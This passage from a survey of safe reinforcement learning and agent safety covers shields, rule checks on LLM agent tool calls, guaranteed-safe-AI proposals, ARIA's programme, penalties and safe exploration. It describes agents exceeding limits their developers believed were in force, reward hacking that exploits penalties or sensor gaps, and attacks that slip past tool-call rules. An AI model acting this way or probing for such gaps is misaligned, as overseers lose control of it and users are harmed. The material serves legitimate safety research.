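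The order of calls can matter too. An agent may need to read confidential files for one task and write to customers for another, but writing to a customer just after reading a confidential file could leak the file's contents. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that Progent's rules apply to single calls, not to sequences. AgentSpec's language has no terms for "before" or "after", but the program behind a check can examine the history of a task, so a designer could write a rule about order by hand.

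Newer systems use temporal logic, as Alshiekh and colleagues did for the water tank. CaMeLoT combines temporal logic with CaMeL so that software can check a plan before running it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes writing rules in a version of the logic that can refer to earlier calls and the data in them, and monitoring those rules with an existing program, MonPoly. The rules in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) can also require a later action, such as a follow-up to a call.

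A record of past calls still doesn't show what may happen next. The drone's shield can predict this because it has a model of the wind, but rules on tool calls have no such model. For example, an agent switching a user's insurance may have permission both to cancel the old policy and to apply for a new one. It might cancel first, and if the new insurer then refuses the application, no call will restore the old policy.

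### Harm that no rule names

Progent's rule for Slack fixed the recipient but not the text, so the agent could have posted a false summary. Shi and colleagues say their method doesn't protect against attacks that change only what an agent writes. It also can't stop attacks that use calls the task needs. The two attacks they left out of AgentDojo were of this kind, and tried to make the agent book the wrong hotel.

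*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the broader criticism that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing rules by hand.

Rules are especially weak when a single tool can do almost anything. A call to a programming tool has one argument, a whole program. AgentSpec's rules search this program for signs of danger, such as a web address that isn't on an approved list. A program that does the same harm in a form the rules don't recognise can still run.

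Finally, a check has no effect on actions that don't pass through it. One version of Progent, for instance, can't control the agent's built-in tools. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had acted outside limits the developers believed were in force.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Software can guarantee that an agent never emails a stranger, but whether an email harms someone depends on what happens after the agent sends it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that a guarantee about outcomes needs a model of the world. They propose that developers of powerful AI systems should provide three things:

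- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The drone's shield uses small versions of all three. Its world model is the game against the wind, its specification is G ¬collision, and its verifier is the algorithm that works backwards from the crash. Dalrymple and colleagues extend this approach to systems far too complex for such an algorithm. Their world model can be a range of possible models with different probabilities, and their specification can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

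The verifier's strongest result is a proof that the system always meets the specification. If it can't prove that, it can prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A still weaker result is an estimate of that limit that is guaranteed only to become accurate as the computer does more work. Like Perkins and Barto, Dalrymple and colleagues assume nothing about how the AI system works inside.

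They also grade world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit | None |
| 1 | A learned simulator that people can't inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against models written by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that people can't inspect |
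| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully checked | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties |
| 4 | Models proven to be consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules written by AI and checked by people |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
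| 7 | – | Everything that people might want in any situation |

The payment rule is a level 3 specification. It needs no world model because it concerns only what the agent does, and the software can enforce it in any possible world. A specification that forbids harm does need a world model, because whether a payment causes harm depends on the world.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argued that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the current state of the world to prove strong guarantees. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology. Scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does, and he thinks the models some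 proposals require are far beyond the state of the art.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the general objection, arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. For example, if the chance of the model being wrong is at most one in a thousand at each step, a plan that is safe under the model is safe in reality for 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent, which is too low to be useful.

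These proposals would handle human behaviour much as the drone's shield handles the wind, by requiring the system to be safe whatever people do. This avoids having to predict people, but it can again leave the system with no safe action.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, someone must be able to build an accurate world model. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can check.

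Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough for a useful proof.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one proponent argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. Another commenter, who also supports verified software, found the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic". The proponent's argument works best for things that people design, such as software, rather than for the human body, which nobody can redesign to make it easier to verify.

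### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's task becomes more open-ended. For example, a rule might forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

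Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that such limits are fundamental, not just practical. One of Young's arguments is that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so some cases may take too long to solve. But this alone doesn't show that the limits are fundamental, because computing a permissive policy is also NP-hard, and solvers have still done it for some large models.

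Dalrymple and colleagues mainly propose replacing "harm" with a more precise requirement suited to the task. A self-driving car could be required to obey traffic law and avoid injuring people. An AI system that designs medicines could be required to keep the predicted potency of a dangerous molecule below a limit. For concepts that are hard to define, a neural network could learn the meaning from examples, or the verifier could check several specifications at once.

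These substitutes make proof more realistic by narrowing what it covers. A molecule below the potency limit can still be harmful in a way the limit doesn't measure. An agent that searches hard for a way to meet a substitute may also find one its designers never intended, just as agents exploit flawed rewards. Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing by pushing further.

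### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple led at first. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs first.

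ARIA has since changed the plan twice. It had intended to pay a team £18 million to develop AI systems for this kind of work, but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected ordinary progress in AI to provide many of the same abilities soon. The programme moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a call for projects in areas such as energy and transport, and turned to cybersecurity.

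Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Under the new plan, AI agents would write software together with proofs that it is correct, and a small, trusted program would check the proofs. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so the agents could do most of the work without anyone having to trust them. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of something hard to find but easier to check.

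Software suits this approach because its rules are already written down. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, though he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. The new plan is therefore much closer to what the critics accept. But the change doesn't show that they were right about the original plan. ARIA abandoned that plan because of rapid progress in AI and the politics of gatekeepers, before anyone had tested it at scale.

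Ammann expects that as AI finds proofs more easily, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. She also leaves open how much AI agents can help the programme if they become less reliable or less well aligned than they are now.

According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android phones and tablets. ARIA opened another funding call in September 2026 and expects to fund a few more projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

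## How restriction differs from penalties in the reward

The drone's shield, the car's braking rule and the checks on tool calls all remove actions. Another approach is to leave every action available and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. With a suitable penalty, the best policy can be the same as under a restriction. But such a penalty is hard to find, and even with one, an agent that is still learning behaves differently than it would under a restriction.

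### Two routes and the size of the penalty

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The risky route pays 10 per trip, but on 1 per cent of trips the robot falls into a canal. The safe route pays 9, and the robot never falls in. To keep the sums simple, the robot receives its 10 even when it falls. If the designer subtracts a penalty p for each fall, the risky route is worth 10 − 0.01p on average. The robot prefers the safe route only if

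10 − 0.01p < 9,

so p must exceed 100.

If falls are ten times rarer, 0.001p must exceed 1, so p must exceed 1,000. If falls are as common as before but the safe route gives a reward of only 5, p must exceed 500. In general, the penalty must exceed the reward the agent gives up by being safe, divided by the probability of failure. The designer therefore must know roughly how often failure occurs, as well as how bad it is. Improving the robot can make a penalty stop working. With a penalty of 500, the original robot takes the safe route, but a robot with better tyres that falls in only once per thousand trips takes the risky one.

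The designer can forbid the risky route knowing only that a fall is possible. The ban reduces the agent's reward by 1 per trip, no matter how rare falls are.

A penalised agent that learns from its own trips also has to discover how often it falls. If the risky route causes an average of one fall per thousand trips, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of making its first thousand risky trips without falling. Until the first fall, the risky route looks better however large the penalty is, because the agent has never received the penalty.

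### When a large enough penalty is sufficient

A designer who doesn't know the failure rate might choose an enormous penalty. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out when this succeeds. They consider a system that must never enter a set of failure states. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that rewards are bounded above and below. They also assume that once the system leaves the safe region, it fails within some maximum time T, whatever the agent does.

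Under these assumptions, there is provably a finite threshold p\*. With any penalty above p\*, every optimal policy is safe from every state in the safe region and achieves the same return as the best safe policy. Larger penalties don't reduce this return, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

This argument depends on the system having no randomness. In Massiani and colleagues' system, an agent that leaves the safe region is certain to fail, so the penalty only has to outweigh what the agent can gain before it fails. A trip on the risky route, by contrast, may end well, so the penalty needed to deter the agent grows without limit as falls become rarer.

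However, the penalty arrives only when the system fails, and the agent discounts later rewards. If the system moves in steps and failure comes T steps after the agent leaves the safe region, a penalty of p counts for only γᵀp. The formula for p\* therefore divides by γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies the threshold by about 3 if T is 10 and by about 194 if T is 50.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. They give it a deliberately bad reward: it loses 1 per second while driving to the far end of the shelf, and gains 1 per second while falling off the near end. Here, a reward t seconds away counts for e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means that the agent looks further ahead. For a shelf that takes 5 seconds to cross, their formula gives these thresholds:

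| τ, in seconds | Duration of the fall, in seconds | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 295 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 59 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 |

The penalty must be much larger if the agent is short-sighted or falls for a long time. But looking further ahead can also raise the required penalty, which is higher at τ = 10 than at τ = 1 because the agent counts more of the reward it loses by driving to the far end. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable, so here the penalty would apply when the robot leaves the shelf rather than when it hits the ground.

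The threshold also depends on how the designer defines the reward for the task. In another simulation, a satellite had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When it received a reward of 1 in its target state and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When it received 1 for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be about 111. This second reward also rewarded the satellite in states where it was moving too fast to avoid failure.

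To calculate p\*, the designer needs to know the longest possible time to failure and the best return that a safe policy can earn from the worst state in the safe region. A designer who knew the safe region could instead restrict the policies directly. In theory, she can avoid the calculation by choosing a huge penalty, but Massiani and colleagues note that in practice this can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Researchers sometimes test very different penalties. For example, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with penalties of 1 and 1,000.

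The theorem applies only to optimal policies, and an agent still in training doesn't have one yet. The proof also requires exact values for every state. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough when a neural network approximates these values.

### A penalty of minus infinity

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) makes the penalty infinite. It adds log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is 1 if a step causes damage and 0 if it doesn't. The added term is 0 for a harmless step and minus infinity for a damaging one, so a policy with any chance of causing damage has an expected return of minus infinity. The risky route therefore has the same expected return whether the robot falls in on 1 per cent of trips or 0.1 per cent.

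They prove that the value of any policy then separates into two parts:

value = expected return from the ordinary rewards + barrier.

A policy's barrier is 0 if the policy is certain never to cause damage, and minus infinity otherwise. Each action in each state also has a barrier, which is 0 if the agent can take that action and still be certain of avoiding damage. The safe policies are exactly those that never choose an action whose barrier is minus infinity. The barriers therefore determine which actions are allowed, and restricting the agent to those actions is equivalent to putting an infinite penalty on the others.

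Because the barrier doesn't depend on the ordinary rewards, a designer can give the agent a new task without recalculating which actions are safe. An agent can also learn the barrier without estimating any probabilities. As soon as an action causes damage, or leads to a state where every action is already forbidden, the algorithm forbids it permanently. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected time to find every unsafe action is finite. But their upper bound on this time is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero transition probability, so making the rarest transition ten times less likely makes the bound ten times larger.

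Their agent starts without a model, so it can't avoid unsafe events while it learns the barrier. The barrier is a restriction, but it protects the agent only after the agent has found the dangers by experience.

In one test, a simulated robot had to drive around an obstacle in a 5-metre square. One agent could choose only actions that a previously learnt barrier allowed, while the other could choose any action. Both lost 100 points of reward for a crash, gained 100 for reaching the goal, and lost an amount equal to their distance from the goal at each step. After 50,000 training episodes, the restricted agent reached the goal in all 100 test runs and the other agent in 49.

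This comparison leaves out the 2 million earlier episodes used to learn the barrier, during which the robot could crash. The crash penalty was also small compared with the rest of the reward. A robot that wandered for 100 steps at about 4 metres from the goal would lose about 250 in discounted reward, so a crash could reduce the total less than failing to find the way.

### Limits on expected cost

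Chow and colleagues modeled their robot among obstacles as a constrained MDP, in which the goal is to maximize the expected return J(π) while keeping the expected safety cost J_c(π) at or below d. The policies that meet this limit form a subset of the policy space, as they do under a restriction, but many algorithms for solving the problem use a penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to fall into the canal on at most 0.5 per cent of trips. The best policy within this limit takes the risky route half the time and earns 9.5 on average. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only best one. With a penalty below 100, the robot always takes the risky route, and with a penalty above 100 it always takes the safe one. At exactly 100, both routes are worth 9, so every mixture of them scores the same, even taking the risky route every time. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and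 conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

If the robot has to settle on one route, it may not choose the best one under any penalty. Suppose there is also a middle route that gives a reward of 9.3 and has a 0.5 per cent risk of a fall. It is the best single route within the limit. But it beats the safe route only if the penalty is below 60, and it beats the risky route only if the penalty is above 140, so no penalty makes the robot choose it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes the same problem in general terms and adds that a designer can't check whether it arises without first solving the constrained task.

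*Lagrangian methods* adjust the penalty during training. The agent maximises J(π) − λJ_c(π), where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm replaces λ with

max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable level of risk and lets the algorithm look for the penalty.

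For the two original routes, suppose λ starts at zero and η is 1,000. The robot takes the risky route and exceeds its limit by 0.005 falls per trip, so λ rises by 5 each round. λ takes 20 rounds to reach 100, and the robot exceeds the limit in all of them. Once λ passes 100, the robot switches to the safe route. This lowers λ, so the robot soon switches back. Over many rounds, the robot meets the limit on average but exceeds it in about half of them.

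Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to reduce this delay and oscillation by adding a correction that acts only when the agent is over the limit. The correction grows with the excess, but it is weaker where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot, so the agent is less likely to overshoot. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also reports less oscillation with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a further penalty for exceeding the limit.

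Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks with an average cost limit of 25 per episode. Near the end of training, CSPO was within the limit on all nine. A standard Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded it on four, though by less than 1 on two of these. EPO, which uses an adaptive penalty, met the limit on eight tasks but earned less reward than CSPO on all but one.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how often each method broke the limit, but they started counting only after the first 30 per cent of training, so these results provide little evidence about safety early in training.

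### Rules imposed through reward

A designer can also write the safety objective separately from the task, as with a shield, but enforce it through reward. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that rewards the agent for obeying, though it is named after a device in *Star Wars* that restricts what a droid can do.

In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and earns a reward for each delivery. The designer adds a rule that the robot must serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot can't recognise people or judge their ages, but a separate component, the *bolt*, can. The bolt translates the rule into an automaton, much as a shield does, and uses it to track the robot's progress. It sends the robot the automaton's current state and gives it extra reward for satisfying the rule.

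De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy for the combined rewards if the agent observes the automaton's state as well as its own. In a simulated party with two guests, the robot learnt to follow the rule in about a minute. The bolt works without a model of how the robot's actions affect the guests. The same bolt can also work with different agents. In the video game *Breakout*, two agents with different abilities learnt to clear the bricks from left to right with the same bolt.

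A shield for the party would need a model of what each delivery does, but it could then block a glass of wine before it reached a child, whereas the bolt can only withhold reward. If the robot earned more from an extra delivery than from following the rule, its best policy would break the rule, so the designer has to scale the bolt's rewards to the robot's own. De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee obedience during or after training.

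### Counting violations during training

Two agents can be equally safe at the end of training after causing very different amounts of damage. *CRAX* (2026), a collection of test tasks, therefore measures how far each method exceeds its safety limit over all of training. On two of its tasks, even an unconstrained agent finished within the limit. A low violation total on such a task is weak evidence for a safety method, because the agent had little to gain from being unsafe.

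Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a slippery grid with lava. All the agents gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava, and some also had a shield that limited their risk. The shielded agents slipped in only a few times. The unshielded agent learnt to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The penalty was no larger than the reward for reaching the goal, so it may have been too small to make a longer, safer path worthwhile.

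*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) counted constraint violations over ten training runs. An agent whose shield had perfect information about which actions were safe had no violations. The paper's own method, which estimates the safe limits by planning ahead, also had none, though it cut many episodes short early in training. Two other methods, RAC and LNT, violated the constraints during training. RAC eventually earned more reward than the paper's method, so the safer training meant giving up some reward.

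In some comparisons, agents trained with penalties also commit violations after training. *Learning When to Act* replaced its run-time check with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same safety condition. The final quadrotor policies had a violation rate of about 59 per cent, whereas the check prevents all violations by design. On the pendulum, the average rate was 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that some runs had very few violations and others had them most of the time. The penalised agents also waited less between commands, although longer waits were one of the aims.

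These counts leave out the training runs that researchers use to choose a penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the researchers tried six penalties, from 0.1 to 1, and kept the one with the fewest violations. They also tried several cost limits and step sizes for a Lagrangian method. In a simulator, this search takes only computing time, but on a real robot, every rejected setting would have caused more violations.

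### Reward hacking and the edge of the restriction

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Hunt and colleagues' cleaning task gave the agent an incentive to do this, because hitting an obstacle produced more mess to clear up. Suppose each collision produced mess worth 8 points. With a penalty of 5 points per collision, the agent would still gain 3, so it would keep hitting obstacles. A ban on collisions would prevent this however many points the mess was worth.

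An agent can also exploit the way a penalty is measured. If a robot loses points whenever its bump sensor detects a collision, it can learn to scrape along walls on a side that has no sensor. A restriction based on the robot's position would prevent this, as long as the position is measured accurately and the walls are in the model.

A restriction doesn't change what the agent is rewarded for, so the agent keeps pursuing that reward as far as the restriction allows. The heating agent in Indiana saved energy partly by keeping the house cooler, and its 17°C limit didn't prevent this. An agent that searches for high rewards is more likely than a random one to find a gap in the rules that raises its reward.

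Suppose the designer forbids the risky route, but another route has a reward of 9.8 and a danger missing from her model. The restricted robot will choose it over the safe route. If failures don't lower its reward, it will keep choosing that route after an accident. A robot with a penalty would probably choose this route at first too, but each accident would lower its estimate of the route's value. A penalty can therefore help with dangers that nobody foresaw, as long as the robot survives them and something records the failure.

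A large penalty for failure doesn't necessarily keep an agent away from the edge of the safe region. Massiani and colleagues prove that, once the penalty is above a threshold p\*, the best return from any state in the safe region no longer depends on the penalty. In a system without randomness, a car that always stops a centimetre from a wall never incurs the penalty. To keep the car further away, the designer has to penalise closeness to the wall or move the boundary of the restriction.

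### The case for penalties

The main advantage of a penalty is that the designer only has to recognise failure when it happens and doesn't need a model that predicts which actions could lead to it. Violations during training may not matter if the agent learns in a simulator. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems.

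Penalties also suit requirements that only need to hold approximately. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends them for this purpose and says they are much more robust in practice than methods that try to satisfy constraints exactly. In a cooling plant, for example, water slightly above its temperature limit may do little harm, while water far above it may damage equipment. A penalty can grow with the excess, whereas a strict limit of 45°F allows 44.9°F and forbids 45.1°F.

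A graded penalty also lets the agent take a risk that is worth taking. If a fall into the canal only scratched the robot's paint, and the penalty were 20, the risky route would earn an average reward of 9.8. Banning it would then lose an average of 0.8 per trip, just as the restriction on the pendulum made its final policy slower. To set the penalty, the designer must measure the harm of failure in the same units as the reward, which is easy for scratched paint but much harder for an injured pedestrian.

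Designers can forbid the worst outcomes and penalise lesser ones, or penalise an agent for relying on its safety check, but they still have to choose the size of the penalty. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum tests, raising the weight on the second kind of penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the average return from about −13 to −29, although the safety check had hardly needed to intervene even at the lower weight.

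## What has to be known beforehand

Unlike a penalty, a restriction requires the designer to know something about the danger before the agent starts acting. The table shows what that knowledge was in each case and what happens if it is wrong.

| Case | What was known | Who supplied it | What it guaranteed | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and robot arm | Equations of motion, a Lyapunov function | Control engineers | Reaching the target in bounded time; for the arm, also staying in a bounded region | With enough friction, the pendulum may lose energy and never swing up |
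| Drone in a grid | Every possible result of each move | The designer | No collision, ever | An unmodelled gust can cause a crash |
| Risk limit | Probabilities of those results, or ranges for them | The designer, or estimates from data | A limit on the probability of disaster | The true risk can exceed the limit |
| Car | Equations of motion, braking and acceleration rates | The designer, with a theorem prover | Never hitting the obstacle | The car can obey the rule and still crash |
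| Quadrotor benchmark | Equations of motion, the largest disturbance | The researchers | Staying in the safe region | A stronger disturbance can push it out |
| Cooling plant | Tolerable settings and readings | Facility managers and engineers | Settings within their limits | Equipment or occupants can suffer within the limits |
| Agent with software tools | Which tool calls are acceptable | Designers, users or a language model | No forbidden call goes through | A harmful call that no rule covers goes through |

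In the last two cases, the guarantee covers the agent's commands but not their effects, because nobody had a proven model of the effects.

### Four requirements

For the basic safety proof to hold for a real machine, the designer needs four things:

- a correct statement of what is unsafe
- a *conformant model*, which allows for everything the real system can do that matters for safety
- a reliable reading of the current state
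- a start inside the safe region.

In the drone's five-column grid, any one of these can fail while the other three hold. If a power line crosses cell 2C and nobody listed it as unsafe, the shield lets the drone fly into it. If the model wrongly rules out gusts that blow the drone due east, one can carry it from 3B to 4B, where the next gust may cause a crash. If the position sensor shows 1A when the drone is in 2A, the shield lets the drone fly east into the dangerous cell 3A. And if the drone takes off from 3A, the wind can force a crash whatever the shield does.

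A monitor like Fulton and Platzer's can detect the wrong model but not the missing power line, because a drone approaching the line moves exactly as predicted.

Conformance has a simple formal meaning when the objective allows no risk. Let M(s, a) be the set of results that the model allows for action a in state s, and R(s, a) the set of results that can really occur. The model is conformant if

R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a).

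If every result in M(s, a) lies in the safe region, so does every result in R(s, a), and the proof carries over to the real system. The proof uses this condition only for admissible actions taken in the safe region. The model can therefore be completely wrong about what happens after a forbidden action, and the worst consequence is that a safe action is forbidden unnecessarily.

A limit on risk also requires accurate probabilities. Suppose the model gives gusts a probability of one in ten and the true figure is one in five. The model still lists every possible result, so the absolute shield is as safe as before. But the true risk of flying north from 3A is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, not the 1 per cent calculated from the model.

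Tests can't prove that a model is conformant, only that it isn't. If gusts from the west occurred on 0.3 per cent of moves, the drone would still have about a 5 per cent chance of meeting none in 1,000 moves. The designer can add these gusts to the model as a precaution, but the drone then has fewer admissible actions.

### Why the safety model can be small

A model used to earn reward has to include how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth. A model used to build an absolute shield can leave out both, as in the water tank example, along with anything else that doesn't affect safety.

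Suppose a drone has 100 possible positions, 50 battery levels and 20 possible destinations. A model for planning deliveries would have 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 states, but a safety model for avoiding buildings needs only the 100 positions. If the designer adds the objective of never running out of power, the safety model needs the battery level too, but still not the destination, so it grows to 100 × 50 = 5,000 states.

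A designer can sometimes leave a variable out of the model even if it affects safety. For example, if gusts carry a drone further when its package is light, the designer can leave out the weight and assume that every gust carries the drone as far as it would with the lightest package. The smaller model is still conformant, but it is too strict for a drone with a heavy package.

This saving depends on knowing which facts are irrelevant to safety. For an agent that handles email and payments, almost any fact about the recipient could matter, and critics doubt that anyone could build an adequate model of that kind.

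### Policies that can always return

Much of the research on safe exploration tries to replace some of this knowledge with a weaker assumption. One approach requires that the agent can always return to its starting state, so the designer doesn't have to list unsafe states. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares this to how people learn. A novice with a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, and a skier avoids a valley with no lift out.

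In their method, the designer has a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs the agent might be in. The agent starts at a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random time, when it switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home) ≥ δ.

This probability covers both chance events and the designer's uncertainty about which MDP is the real one.

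A way home must exist, and the agent must know which way it is. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and the other to a pit. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it has only an even chance of returning.

The designer also can't replace her belief over MDPs with a single average MDP. Suppose the agent goes through a door that closes behind it, and there is an even chance that the door has locked. The probability of getting home is 50 per cent, because pushing a locked door repeatedly doesn't help. In the average MDP, however, each push has an independent 50 per cent chance of opening the door, so ten pushes succeed with a probability of 99.9 per cent.

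Moldovan and Abbeel also give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, so no list of admissible actions can separate them. A limit on total risk raises the same difficulty.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the average MDP, but subtract a correction for uncertainty from the estimated probability of getting home. For the door, each push adds 0.5 for its chance of success and subtracts 0.5 for uncertainty, so the estimate is 0. This is safe but very cautious, since the true probability is 0.5. With this correction, standard methods can solve the problem, and the approach worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

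The guarantee depends on how accurate the designer's belief about the environment is. If the designer is certain that a door never locks, the method lets the agent through even if the door can lock behind it. The objective also counts only harm that stops the agent from returning, so a robot that injures a bystander and then returns still meets it. The belief must also link conditions in different places, so that the agent can learn about a slope before driving onto it. Without such links, the agent could find out whether an action is safe only by trying it.

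### Growing outward from a known safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes this connection between places explicit. The agent knows where each action will take it, but not which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), and the agent must visit only states where r(s) is at least a threshold h. It starts in a small set of states known to be safe and can take noisy measurements of r in the states it visits.

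The key assumption is that r changes gradually. Between two states a distance d apart, it differs by at most L × d, where the designer supplies L. The agent models r with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, which gives a lower bound l(s′) on the safety value of each state s′. It classifies another state s as safe if

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

for some state s′ already in its safe set.

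Suppose a rover stands in cell 0 of a row of cells one metre apart, with h = 0 and L = 2 per metre. It measures the safety value r several times in cell 0 and obtains a lower bound of 4.8. The value must then be at least 2.8 in cell 1 and at least 0.8 in cell 2, so both are safe. In cell 3 the value could be as low as −1.2, so the rover must not go there yet.

The rover next checks that it can reach each new cell through safe cells and get back. If it can drive down a ledge from cell 1 to cell 2 but not back up, and there is no other safe way back, cell 2 stays off limits even though it is safe to stand on. Otherwise the rover can drive to cell 2 and measure again. If the new lower bound is 3, cell 3 must have a safety value of at least 1, and the safe set grows by another cell.

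All of this depends on L. If the safety value can really change by 5 per metre, the measurement in cell 0 shows only that cell 2 has a value of at least −5.2, so the rover may drive into danger on its first trip.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The theorem requires L to be correct, the Gaussian process to suit the function, and the measurement noise to have a known limit.

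A simulation tested the method on a map of a real area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not check for a way back got stuck early on. Another version checked for a way back but ignored the slope limit, and it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.

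However, Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings in the test than the theorem requires, and aimed for safety at each measurement rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to make the rover both safe and able to explore. On an unfamiliar planet, the designer would have to choose these settings without knowing the terrain.

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the idea of expanding a safe set outward to systems with unknown dynamics. Their method uses a Lyapunov function to identify states from which a policy is safe under a cautious model. The agent collects data in those states, which improves the model and lets the method certify a larger set as safe.

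### Starting from a safe policy

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, try to do without a handmade Lyapunov or barrier function. They begin with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and the agent learns both a model and a *barrier certificate*, a function h with three properties:

- h is at least 0 in the starting state.
- h is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- If h is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 in every next state that the model considers possible under the current policy.

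A system with such a certificate can never enter an unsafe state, as long as the model is accurate about what is possible. Luo and Ma represent h with a neural network whose structure ensures the first two properties. To obtain the third, they search for states where it fails and train the network to satisfy it there.

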